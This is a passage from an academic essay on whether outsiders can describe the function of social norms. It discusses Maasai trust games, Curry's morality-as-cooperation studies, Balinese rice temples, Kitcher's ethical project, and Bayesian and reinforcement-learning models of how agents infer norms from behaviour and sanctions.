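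Half the pairs heard only the rules, and the other half also heard one sentence in their own language: "This is an osotua game." *Osotua* literally means "umbilical cord," and the Maasai use it for a lasting bond between people who help each other in need. A partner asks only for what he needs and receives no more than that. The gifts are not debts and may all go in one direction for years.

| | Rules only | "This is an osotua game" |
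|---|---|---|
| Share of his money that the first player gave | 38% | 31% |
| Share of his total that the second player returned | 32.5% | 25.5% |

First players in the osotua games also expected over a quarter less in return. Each shilling they gave added two to the pair's total, so the average pair ended with about 262 shillings, compared with 276 in the games without the sentence. Cronk thinks the sentence moved players away from the idea of an investment and towards giving what someone needs, which calls for restraint. He rejects the conclusion an observer counting money would draw, that talk of osotua had made people slightly worse at cooperating, or less trusting. In the osotua games, second players returned a larger share when the first player had given less.

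The differences are modest. The fall in first players' gifts was statistically significant only after Cronk excluded five men he had interviewed about osotua beforehand, and he used tests that could detect a change in only one direction. He also gave the plain rules to the first 25 men who arrived each day and the extra sentence to the next 25, so any difference between early and late arrivals could have affected the results.

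Still, the games suggest that a local concept can change what counts as a proper gift while the money stays the same, as we would expect from premise 3. The men who heard only the rules are evidence for the other side. They also knew about osotua, but those who gave more expected more back, as investors anywhere would, so being Maasai did not make them treat every exchange as osotua.

Osotua itself is not an example for premise 2. Herders can lose their animals suddenly, and osotua partners spread that risk by helping each other in need. An outsider could check, without using the concept of osotua, whether families with such partners are more likely to keep enough animals to live on.

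### Seven kinds of cooperation

So far, premise 3 has held up better than premise 2. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation challenges premise 2 more broadly. It treats morality as a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of social life, and takes those problems from evolutionary biology and game theory instead of from any community. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse list seven types of cooperation and predict that people everywhere will judge the corresponding behaviour to be good.

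| Problem | Behaviour that people should judge good |
|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Caring for children, helping family |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Loyalty to the group, adopting local conventions |
| Exchange that free riders could exploit | Returning favours, taking revenge, making amends |
| Conflict, for those who show strength | Bravery, skill |
| Conflict, for those who give way | Respect, obedience, humility |
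| Dividing something in dispute | Compromise, fair shares |
| Deciding who keeps something | Respecting prior possession |

To test this, they chose sixty societies from around the world from an archive of ethnographies. Each had to have at least 1,200 pages of description, according to Whitehouse's book *Inheritance*, as quoted in Vridar's *Universals of Morality Without God* (2024). Coders searched the passages that the archive had indexed under ethics for mentions of the seven kinds of behaviour and recorded whether people in the society considered the behaviour good or bad.

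They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region.

This is substantial evidence, because the coders could have found societies that condemned bravery or despised people who returned favours, and they didn't. An observer who arrives in an unfamiliar community expecting rules about kin, exchange, disputes and possessions will probably find them. The observer can describe the problems those rules address, at least in outline, without the community's help. So premise 2 looks false for a large class of norms.

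Curry had made a stronger claim in a 2018 essay for ProSocial World, that morality is always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon. The study can't establish that because of what the coders were looking for.

### What the coders could find

A coder who searches ethnographies for seven kinds of cooperation can record only what fits them. Rules about food, dress or purity might fill half an ethnography without counting against the theory. Curry and colleagues predict that purity is not a separate area of morality, but this kind of search does not test that prediction. In a better test, readers who had never heard of the theory would list everything people praised or condemned, and only then sort the list.

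Some of the categories also imply that the act is wrong. Theft is wrongful taking, so describing an act as theft usually condemns it. Suppose a man takes a yam from his cousin's garden without asking, which people in one village regard as sharing and people in another regard as stealing. A coder could correctly record that both villages disapprove of theft, although they disagree about whether taking the yam was theft. The result wasn't true by definition alone, since a coder could record admiration for a theft, as the case from Chuuk shows. But the agreement may come partly from the ethnographers' vocabulary.

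The theory can also explain exceptions. Curry and colleagues allow that people will condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. The thief in Chuuk could count as brave, so admiration for him would be a case of one type of cooperation outweighing another. These may be good explanations, but someone has to decide which cooperation is larger, and that depends on whose gains count. The bakers who agreed to keep prices high raised the same difficulty.

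Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, replaced the coders with software. They compiled lists of words for the seven types and counted them in accounts of morality from another 196 societies, which brought the total to 256. Again they found most of the types in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people made their living. Using software avoids the errors coders make when they are tired or when they read a doubtful passage as they hope to. However, the word lists were based on the seven types, and so was the earlier coding used to validate the counts. Agreement between the two methods therefore shows that the software can do the coders' job, but not whether the categories were the right ones. A count of words such as "brave" also shows only that a text discusses bravery, and someone has to read the passage to learn what people there think of it.

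### From a type of cooperation to a particular norm

Even if all seven types are universal, each leaves much unspecified. "Adopting local conventions" is the clearest case, since it approves of whatever the conventions are. Revenge counts as a form of reciprocity, but the earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues cite found that only 48 of 80 cultures prescribed it. Vengeance by a victim's relatives was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38. An observer who knew that Sicilians valued reciprocity could not have inferred from this whether they required revenge or whether they would accept money instead.

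The same gap appears in the games, where the seven types can accommodate how both the Au and the Orma played, but nobody could have used them to predict it. The Au's refusal of large gifts they can't repay fits the idea that people should return favours, and the Orma's giving according to wealth fits the idea that people should help their group. Leibo and colleagues likewise hold that the content of a community's standards depends on its culture and is often arbitrary.

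In the care home, the custom of waiting for the long-standing resident's nod could belong to at least four of the types. It might show respect for her, recognise that she has always had charge of the television, divide viewing time without an argument, or be the local convention. Respect and fair division lead to different choices on the afternoon when she is in hospital. The other two types don't settle the matter, because prior possession might pass to whoever is holding the remote control, and the convention covers only the days when she is present.

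## Ways to state the function without circularity

Curry's seven types are one of several substitutes for a community's own concepts. Theorists can instead measure material outcomes such as harvests, or trace all norms to one problem that every human group has. They can also describe a role and let each community fill in the details, or define norms, sanctions and groups together.

### Measuring the harvest

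Rice farmers on Bali share rivers, and those upstream get the water first. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, describe a trade-off between water and pests. If neighbours all plant at once, their demand for water peaks together and the farmers downstream run short. If they plant at different times, pests can always move to a field where rice is growing. Pest losses are about 1 per cent when neighbours harvest together, but can exceed 50 per cent when some fields are always in crop.

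Lansing and Miller's model has one upstream farmer and one downstream farmer, who each choose between two planting dates. Suppose a full crop is worth 100. If they plant on the same date, the downstream farmer loses 30 to water shortage. If they plant on different dates, each farmer loses 40 to pests.

| | Same date | Different dates |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream farmer's harvest | 100 | 60 |
| Downstream farmer's harvest | 70 | 60 |

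Both farmers do better if they plant on the same date, whichever date it is. If they choose at random, they average 80 and 65. The specification F therefore contains two rules, one for each date, and the farmers only need a way to choose between them. On one stretch of the Petanu river, representatives of ten subaks (farmers' associations) meet once a year at a water temple to choose a planting schedule. The temple needs no power to punish, because nobody gains by planting on a different date.

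In 1993, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a simulation of 172 subaks. After each simulated year, every subak compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copied the schedule of any that had done better. Within ten years the schedules settled into a stable pattern that matched the one under the temples. When Lansing and Miller reran the simulation with much milder pests, the large blocks of fields that shared a schedule disappeared.

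A harsher test came in the 1970s, when the government required farmers to grow new, high-yielding rice two or three times a year, and they abandoned the temple schedules. Pests multiplied, and some areas lost almost their whole crop. The farmers pressed to bring coordination back, against the advice of officials who had regarded the temples as a "rice cult".

All this describes what the temples achieve without mentioning the Goddess of the Lake, to whom they are dedicated. But it depends on someone choosing yield as the measure. Lansing and Kremer made that choice in their simulation, where each subak copied whichever neighbour harvested most and could not pursue anything else. The simulation supports the claim that each subak reached a point where none of its neighbours was harvesting more. This is weaker than the Santa Fe Institute's claim that the temple networks maximised rice yields.

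Stating the function in terms of yield also requires specifying whose yield. Suppose pests reduce each farmer's harvest by only 25 when the planting dates differ. The downstream farmer now prefers different dates, which give him 75 instead of 70, while the upstream farmer still prefers the same date. No choice of dates is stable, and if both choose at random, the upstream farmer averages 87.5 and the downstream farmer 72.5, for a total of 160. If the pests then get worse and the loss rises to 40, both farmers will want to plant together, and the total rises to 170. Lansing and Miller point out this paradox, and also that the downstream farmer loses by it. In this example, his harvest falls from 72.5 to 70. The worse pests therefore helped if the measure is the total harvest, but hurt the downstream farmer if it is each farmer's harvest, and harvest data can't settle which measure is right.

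An outsider can still investigate which outcomes people act on. Lansing and Miller surveyed farmers in three pairs of neighbouring subaks. Upstream farmers worried more about pests and downstream farmers more about water, as the model predicts for people who care about their own harvests. Records of meetings between the heads of subaks show more synchronised planting in years of heavy pest damage and less in years of light rain. These findings are evidence, independent of the researchers' own preference, that harvests affect the planting schedule.

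Whether they explain the temples is disputed. Hauser-Schäublin's *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (2012) reports the anthropologist Andrew Vayda's objection that the two main insect pests were a much smaller threat before the 1960s, and that Lansing had ruled out other explanations from the start. Lansing and his co-author cited colonial reports of rats and mice in the fields. Hauser-Schäublin's own research suggests that rival dynasties competed for supremacy through the temples. If she is right, the schedules may have lasted partly because they served the lords, with good harvests as a side effect. This dispute is about causes, and better historical evidence could in principle resolve it. It doesn't show that only the Balinese can apply the concept "harvest".

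Stating the function in terms of the harvest leaves out the content of the rituals. An outsider could not work out what to offer the goddess from even a complete knowledge of pests. Lansing himself argues that the rituals are a basic ingredient in the organisation of production and do not merely reflect practical constraints.

### One problem for every human group

The philosopher Philip Kitcher hoped to find a single problem behind all ethical norms. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher 2012) starts from psychological altruism, a change in a person's wishes, emotions or intentions in response to someone else's. For example, a forager would eat a whole fish if she were alone, but a hungry companion arrives. If she now wants him to have some, and not because she hopes for something in return, she is an altruist on this occasion. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure if she can see that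 he is hungry and her wishes don't change.

Kitcher argues that the original function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures. On his account, our ancestors, like chimpanzees, could live in groups only because they had some altruism, and its limits kept causing trouble. Chimpanzees repair the damage by grooming, and at tense times may huddle together for up to six hours a day. Humans found a remedy that took less time. They gave themselves rules that prevented quarrels in advance, probably starting with commands to share food and not to attack one another.

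The word "failure" can be descriptive here, as it is in "engine failure", since an observer could, at least in principle, record whether the forager's wishes changed. But by that standard, a woman who won't hand her purse to a thief also shows an altruism failure, because she can see that he wants it and her wishes don't change. Kitcher therefore needs to say which desires call for a response. He holds that the first rules in effect endorsed people's desires for food, water, shelter and safety. The list is sensible, but if a desire counts because the rules endorse it, it can't also help define the problem the rules were invented to solve.

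Kitcher's best-known historical example has the same difficulty. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker, felt uneasy after drawing up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman, and went on to campaign against slavery. Many of his contemporaries denied that ignoring the desires of slaves was an altruism failure. On the bare definition they were plainly wrong, because they knew what the slaves wanted and didn't respond. Yet Kitcher says people had to settle the question through a long conversation. They were discussing whose desires deserved a response, which is a normative question.

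One way to avoid circularity is to count only the trouble that altruism failures cause. Suppose a band has twenty fights a month over meat, and a rule of equal shares reduces them to two. An observer can count fights without deciding who deserved the meat. But if a chief instead took half the meat and beat anyone who complained, and this also reduced the fights to two, he would have solved the problem equally well by that count. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, notes that Kitcher excludes this kind of rule from the ethical project because it treats the symptoms without remedying the failures. Buchanan suspects that Kitcher has moved from a practical aim, avoiding social costs, to a moral one, acknowledging everyone's wishes.

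Kitcher thinks the two aims once went together because early bands needed every adult's cooperation, so nobody could keep the peace while ignoring some members' wishes. Buchanan replies that this equality disappeared long ago, if it ever existed, and that Kitcher doesn't explain why the function should have stayed the same without it.

Smith, in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, proposes that Kitcher should speak only of remedying those failures that would interfere with cooperation. This removes the moral judgement, but what people will cooperate with depends on their present preferences and power, and existing ethical beliefs may have shaped both. If women in some society have learned to expect little, men can concede little and still keep the women's cooperation. As with the trolleys, the norm would already have changed the payoffs used to describe the problem.

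Kitcher's critics also disagree with him about what the original problem was. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions other possibilities, including that people first needed rules to avoid disgusting one another at meals, or to avoid poisons and parasites. *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?* (Braddock and Rosenberg 2012) argues that the history of morality begins well before altruism failures became a problem. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012), Kitcher answers that the problem is more general than his critics assume, since coordination and commitments typically break down because people are not responding to one another.

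"Typically" is a necessary qualification. Two considerate residents who meet in the care home's corridor may each step aside for the other, choose the same side, and collide because both were responding. Even where Kitcher is right, his general problem determines specific rules no more than Curry's types do. An observer could predict some rule about sharing food, but not whether the hunter, the cook or the oldest person divides the meat.

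### A role with blanks to fill

That kind of ignorance matters less if the statement of a norm's function leaves some details open. For example, a rule "settles who yields" in a situation if, whenever two people meet there, something both can see determines which of them waits, and neither gains by being the only one to ignore the rule. This description leaves each community to specify the situation, the visible difference and who waits.

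| Situation | What both people can see | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars on a steep, narrow road in Britain | Which car is climbing | The one coming down |
| Two cars at an unmarked crossroads in France | Which car is on the other's right | The one on the left |
| Two residents who want the same armchair | Who is sitting in it | The one standing |

These rules have no content in common, but an observer can see that they do the same job and compare how well they do it, for example by counting how often people get stuck or start to argue. The Balinese temples also serve as what Lansing and Miller call an external coordination device, a role that a village bell or an agricultural office could fill instead. Officials who saw the temples as a cult overlooked this role, so they removed the temples' authority over planting without replacing it.

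The observer loses the norm's content, as with the dropped telephone call. If two people can differ in ten visible ways, such as age, height or the load they are carrying, there are twenty simple rules for who waits, because each difference allows two rules. For age, either the older or the younger person could wait. There are far more rules that combine several differences. Who waits may also depend on other norms, as when the person of lower rank waits and only the community's own norms determine who ranks lower.

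A sharper objection is that the role itself may contain an outsider's assumptions. "Yielding" suggests that people want to go first. In Iran, a form of politeness called *taarof* leads two people at a doorway to urge each other to go first, and the one who finally goes through has in a sense given in. The theorist can reply by describing only the movement and saying that the rule settles who passes first. This description fits both the British road and the Iranian doorway, but it is even thinner, since it leaves open which position people prefer.

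Roles can also be too easy to find. Among the Hadza, only men who have hunted big game may eat certain cuts of meat (*epeme* meat). One could say the rule's role is to settle who gets which meat. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, reports that a Hadza hunter may believe instead that the rule prevents illness and death. He doubts that the rule is the best solution to either problem. It can still have the role of dividing meat, because that role requires only a settled answer. But if the rule persisted only because people feared falling ill, dividing the meat would be an effect of the rule and not its function.

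### Defining the terms together

All these descriptions use words such as "rule" and "group" that may themselves need explaining. Detel (2008), in *On the Concept of Basic Social Norms*, complains that theorists often define social norms in a rich normative vocabulary they leave unexplained, and that such definitions are "of little help". One account he criticizes is Margaret Gilbert's. Roughly, she holds that a social norm is a group's rule, and that a group has a rule when its members are jointly committed to accepting it as a body. Detel objects that this seems circular, because it explains one kind of rule by the acceptance of a rule. It also takes language, agreements and commitments for granted, although a commitment is already something people can be blamed for breaking.

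Gilbert's account may still describe well how members see their norms. If two people agree to walk together and one strides off alone, the other feels entitled to object, and joint commitment explains why. Detel's complaint is about what the account can explain to someone who has no normative concepts yet.

Detel builds his own definition in steps, starting with regular behaviour and with creatures that can imitate, remember and feel. One creature corrects another if it treats the other in a way that makes conforming behaviour more likely in future. The correction is a sanction if it works by causing a good or bad feeling immediately after the act. A basic social norm is then a practice that members of a community hand down by correcting one another with sanctions. No step uses a term defined later, so the definition isn't circular. However, Detel takes the community as given, so to use the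 definition, someone must already know who the community's members are.

David Lewis, whose account of convention also left the population open, described another method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). A theorist writes down everything the theory claims about the new terms, using old terms that everyone already understands, and then replaces each new term with a variable. The new terms name whatever things make the whole statement true. For norms, the statement might be that there are a set of people G, a pattern of action N, a kind of response S and a recurrent situation P such that:

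1. Members of G often meet one another in P, and each of them is materially better off there if everyone follows N than if no one does.
2. Most members of G follow N in P, and they expect one another to do so.
3. When a member departs from N in P, other members often respond with S, which they rarely do when someone follows N.
4. S is costly to the person who receives it, and members follow N partly because they expect S if they don't.
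5. No larger set of people fits the first four clauses with the same N, S and P.

If G, N, S and P together satisfy all five clauses, then G is a group, N is a norm of that group, S is the sanction that backs the norm, and P is the problem the norm solves. At the care home's snack hatch, G might be the residents, N joining the line at the back, S a glare, and P a dozen people wanting snacks at once. The clauses mention meeting, expecting, responding and being better off, but never use the words "norm", "sanction", "group" or "problem".

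Lewis's method can define terms together without vicious circularity when terms we already understand tie the whole set to something outside it. For example, the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 each contain both unknowns, yet their only solution is x = 6 and y = 4. The equations x = y and y = x, however, are true of any two equal numbers, and defining norms and sanctions only by each other leaves them just as undetermined.

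But joint definitions can have more than one solution, just as the equations x + y = 10 and xy = 24 remain true if x and y change places. Suppose that residents complain whenever the cook serves cold food, and that he serves cold food whenever they have complained. The norm could be to serve food hot, with complaints as the sanction, or it could be not to complain, with cold food as the sanction. If most meals are hot and pass without complaint, both readings can fit every clause of the definition. Michael Smith raised a similar worry about joint definitions of moral and colour terms in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

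The snack queue also has several solutions. It saves time, prevents falls and gives slower residents a chance at the biscuits, so three different situations, or three descriptions of one, could stand in for P. In Lewis's 1970 version, terms with more than one solution name nothing. That seems too strict for norms, since the residents clearly have one even if its purpose is uncertain. A theorist can add clauses, for instance that bystanders who gain nothing also respond with S. If the nurses take the residents' side against the cook, hot food is more likely to be the norm. Each new clause excludes some solutions, but more than one may remain.

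The first clause causes a different difficulty because it makes solving a problem part of what a norm is. The staff's rule about folding towels into triangles wouldn't count as a norm, however fiercely they enforced it. The claim that norms solve problems would also be true by definition, a fault Hempel warned against. It would be better to define group, norm and sanction without the first clause and then investigate which norms solve problems. The function would then be a discovery about norms, although the definition would no longer help anyone make that discovery.

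Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit applied Lewis's method to moral terms in the 1990s. They argued that terms like "fair" and "right" get their meaning from a network of widely shared beliefs, such as that fair acts are usually right and that people have some motive to do what they believe is right. A theorist could treat honour the same way, as whatever a Sicilian family lost through an affair and recovered through marriage or revenge. Like the earlier attempt to explain honour through other local norms, this need not be circular, but it still refers to the community, because the beliefs in the network are the Sicilians' own.

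| Strategy | What an outsider can state | What the community still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Material outcomes | Planting together protects the rice from pests | Which outcomes people act on, how gains and losses should be shared, and the date |
| One general problem | People quarrel when others ignore their wishes | Whose wishes deserve a response, and which rule prevents the quarrels |
| A role with blanks | Some rule settles who passes first | The visible difference that matters, who waits, and any ranking behind it |
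| Joint definition | How a group, its norm and its sanction fit together | Enough examples to choose between rival solutions and, for a concept like honour, the beliefs that define it |

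## Inferring norms from behaviour and sanctions

All four strategies leave out details that only the community can supply, such as which planting date to use or who waits at a doorway. A learner could try to learn these details by watching people, without a theory of what their rules are for. Most computer models of norm learning work this way.

### When more data would not help

Some questions stay open however long the learner watches. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of how people choose as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive record of their choices would be enough to recover preferences that lead to the same behaviour. Someone learning norms needs more than preferences that reproduce the behaviour. If people always walk round the care home's lawn, a record of a million walks would fit a prohibition, a dislike of wet grass, or a habit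 of following the path.

Working out what people want, and then attributing any remaining behaviour to norms, cannot be done without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that these assumptions are needed even for the first step. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R that gives a number to each action in each situation and a planner p that turns those rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes as well as their good sense. In their setup, the learner already knows exactly what the person does in every situation and looks for a pair of p and R that would produce that behaviour.

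Every reward function passes this test, because it can always be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Three pairs of planner and reward function fit whatever a person does, and the table shows them for a resident who walks round the lawn.

| Her rewards | Her planner | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is worth 0 | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards | She wants nothing |
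| Whatever she does is worth 1, and anything else 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | She is perfectly rational |
| Whatever she does is worth −1, and anything else 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | She always does what is worst for her |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that this doesn't help. Adding a few instructions to a program for any pair that fits turns it into a program for one of the three above, so those three are always among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes very few instructions. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a woman who wants to stay off the grass from one who wants to walk on it and always chooses wrongly.

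These proofs hold for programming languages in which such conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any description of a person that we would consider reasonable is more complex than the three in the table, because it must include many detailed facts about human bias. If so, a learner that relied on simplicity would prefer a wrong answer. Once the learner knows roughly how people choose, it can still use simplicity to favour "keep off the lawn" over "keep off the lawn except on the third Tuesday of the month".

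People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could derive these assumptions from observation alone. Whether an outsider can use them depends on how widely they are shared. The assumption that people avoid pain would work almost anywhere. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so some assumptions may belong to the observer's own community.

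Later work has examined how much a learner can recover under each assumption about the planner. For some kinds of irrationality, knowing a person's behaviour and exactly how they depart from rationality is not enough to deduce their preferences, although *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that it always is. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents whose impatience varies with how far off a reward is, as human impatience seems to. They proved that such agents' behaviour generally reveals too little about their preferences to work out which course of action would best satisfy them.

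*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers how to infer the preferences of someone who is still finding out what is good for them. An observer who assumes only that this person's choices improve in the long run can recover their favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. That would be enough to predict that residents take the path, but not what they would do if it flooded. Stronger assumptions about how the person chooses give a limit on the error that depends on how often the person was in each situation.

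Norms add another unknown. Suppose the learner establishes that crossing the lawn is worth −1 to a resident. That value could be due entirely to wet shoes, entirely to what others would think, or half to each. To separate the two, the learner has to watch more than one resident's choices.

### Twenty visitors and one scolding

Suppose the learner compares two hypotheses about the lawn, that there is a norm against crossing it and that people dislike wet grass. On either hypothesis, each visitor has a 95 per cent chance of walking round. The chance that twenty visitors all walk round is therefore 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, on both hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the learner should multiply the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1, so the odds don't change, and they wouldn't change after two thousand visitors either.

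Then one visitor crosses and somebody scolds her. If there is a norm, a crossing leads to a scolding with probability 0.6. If people just dislike wet grass, the probability is 0.02. The scolding therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by 30. A learner who began at odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) is now at 7.5 to 1 (88 per cent).

| Observation | Probability if there is a norm | Probability if people dislike wet grass | Effect on the odds of a norm |
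|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty visitors walk round | 0.36 | 0.36 | None |
| Somebody scolds a visitor who crosses | 0.6 | 0.02 | Multiplied by 30 |
| Nobody scolds a visitor who crosses | 0.4 | 0.98 | Multiplied by 0.41 |
| Four visitors walk round after a dry week | 0.81 | 0.008 | Multiplied by 100 |

The last row assumes that people who only dislike wet grass would walk round a dry lawn 30 per cent of the time. It shows that a learner can sometimes tell the two hypotheses apart without seeing sanctions, if circumstances change so that the hypotheses predict different behaviour. This is useful because a norm that works produces few breaches to learn from. With these numbers, a crossing followed by a scolding happens only about once in 33 visits.

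However, the odds compare only the hypotheses on the list, which may leave out other explanations. If visitors walk round the grass because they like the look of it untrodden, they will do so in dry weather too. And if the scolding came from a gardener who objects to anyone going near his lawn, it is as likely without a norm as with one. The learner would have to see whether anyone else objects.

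### How people infer norms

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked whether ordinary people reason this way. In one of their two stories, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who is watching, may ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy may ask Avery to pick it up.

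The models have five variables, each with two values: whether the norm exists, what each of the two people wants, and what each of them does. To find the probability that the norm exists, the model has to allow for every combination of wants. Suppose that if the norm exists, 80 per cent of diners want to return their trays. These diners still leave their trays behind 5 per cent of the time, and the others do so 40 per cent of the time, so 12 per cent of all diners leave their trays. Suppose that without the norm, 69 per cent do. If Bailey leaves the tray, the odds that the norm exists fall to about a sixth of their original value. If Casey's request is nineteen times as likely with the norm as without it, the odds then rise to about 3.3 times their original value.

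Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States. Some gave the probabilities that the models needed, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if the norm existed. Others saw what the characters did and then judged how likely the norm and the desires were. On average, they thought the norm less likely after a breach and more likely again after a request, as the models predict. The table shows how closely each model's estimates correlated with their judgments.

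| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both what people want and what they do | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect what people do, but not what they want | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect what people do only by changing what they want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the first model, partly because participants' other answers contradicted the assumptions of the second and third. The evidence from the trays is weak, since a model without norms did as well there as the first model. Before anyone in the story had done anything, many participants were already certain that the norms existed. The experiment therefore shows more about how people revise their beliefs about familiar rules than about how they would learn unfamiliar ones.

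The approach depends on norms being shared while desires vary from person to person. Suppose each diner returns the tray 90 per cent of the time if there is a norm, and 50 per cent otherwise. One returned tray multiplies the odds of a norm by 1.8, and five multiply them by 19. But this calculation is valid only if diners choose independently of one another when there is no norm. If they all have the same reason to walk past the tray station, such as an exit beside it, five returned trays may be no better evidence than one. On the lawn, everyone dislikes wet grass for the same reason, so a learner that took desires to be independent would wrongly infer a norm against walking on it.

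### Rules as costs

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built artificial agents that infer rules without seeing any sanctions. The agents live in a small simulated world where they eat apples, which grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly as a river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

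An agent's payoff has a term for norms:

The value of an action is its ordinary reward minus the total expected loss from the rules it would break. The expected loss for each rule is the probability that the rule is in force multiplied by the loss from breaking it.

An agent gains 1 for an apple, and loses 0.01 for each action and 1 for breaking a prohibition. An agent that is 30 per cent sure that its neighbour's apples are forbidden would value taking one at 1 − 0.01 − 0.3, or 0.69. To keep planning manageable, the agents in the experiments used simpler methods than this calculation. Some obeyed a rule only when they were at least 95 per cent sure of it, and others drew a set of rules at random, according to the rules' probabilities, and followed that set for a while.

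Oldenburg and Tan gave the agents a list of 68 candidate rules (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations), each with a starting probability of 5 per cent. Whenever another agent acts, the learner calculates how likely that action would be if a given rule were in force, and updates the rule's probability using Bayes' theorem. It assumes that other agents know the rules, plan as it does, and favour actions with higher value, choosing each with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value.

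Suppose an agent can take an apple worth 1 from a neighbour's land or go on to another worth 0.8. Without a rule against taking the neighbour's apple, the agent goes on 45 per cent of the time. With the rule, the neighbour's apple is worth 0 to the agent, and it goes on 69 per cent of the time. Each time a learner sees an agent pass up a neighbour's apple, the learner's odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of about 1.53. The learner needs to see this 14 times to go from 5 per cent to 95 per cent confidence in the rule.

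This works because the learner knows what apples are worth to everyone. An agent that passes up a good apple is acting against its known interests, and a rule would explain why. The equivalent in the care home would be knowing in advance that nobody minds wet grass. The model avoids the identifiability problem by giving the learner information about other agents' desires that a newcomer would usually have to find out.

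In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. After 75 steps, it had found 25 per cent of those rules, and 47 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. After 300 steps, it had found 83 per cent on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real, which is roughly four real rules and nine that nobody was following. With more watching, it added false rules faster than real ones.

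Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from the way the world worked. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and learners concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Learners also doubted real rules. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. The newcomer ended up only about 40 per cent sure of this rule because it tended to conclude that the rule didn't exist rather than that it was hard to follow.

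### When members are replaced

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether rules could outlast the agents that followed them. They simulated six agents, two in each role, and three of the six knew the rules at the start. When an agent's life ended, a newcomer with low confidence in every rule took over its role. The prohibition on taking apples where few remained survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps, but the agents eventually forgot all the obligations, even when lives lasted 600.

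A newcomer can learn a general prohibition from all five of the others, but a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The agents also chose again every 10 steps which rules to follow, so an agent might set off to clean the river and give up halfway because it had stopped following that rule, which gave newcomers fewer examples to learn from. The loss of obligations may therefore be partly due to how Oldenburg and Tan programmed the agents. The dependence on the number of role models is more likely to hold elsewhere. In a care home with one night nurse, a new night nurse might never see anyone follow the customs of the job.

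Three agents that started with no established rules still came to agree on some. Each assumed that the others were following shared rules, guessed what those rules were, and tried them out, which gave the others something to imitate. Many of the rules were silly, such as one against moving while facing east.

### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, took the opposite approach and made sanctions the only evidence. In one of their two games, players plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the players do best if they all plant the same colour. Half prefer red berries, half prefer green, and none prefer blue. Players can zap anyone within range, freezing them for 25 steps.

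Every player sees every zap. Each has a classifier, a program that learns from images to predict whether the group would zap a player in a given situation. Players get a small bonus for zapping someone when their classifier predicts that others would, and a penalty twice as large when it predicts they wouldn't. Each player therefore learns what the group punishes and joins in punishing it.

Groups with classifiers were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more despite the cost of punishment. But they sometimes settled on blue. If players happened to plant blue berries early on and zapped those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. The groups also did much worse if the classifiers kept learning throughout. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once players stop doing something forbidden, the classifier gets no more examples of it and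 may stop labelling it as forbidden. They solved this by stopping the classifier's learning at a fixed point, but a robot in a community with changing norms would need to keep learning.

### What each method takes for granted

| | Tan and Ong | Oldenburg and Tan | Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to the group | Everyone in the story | Every agent in the world, with visible roles | Every player |
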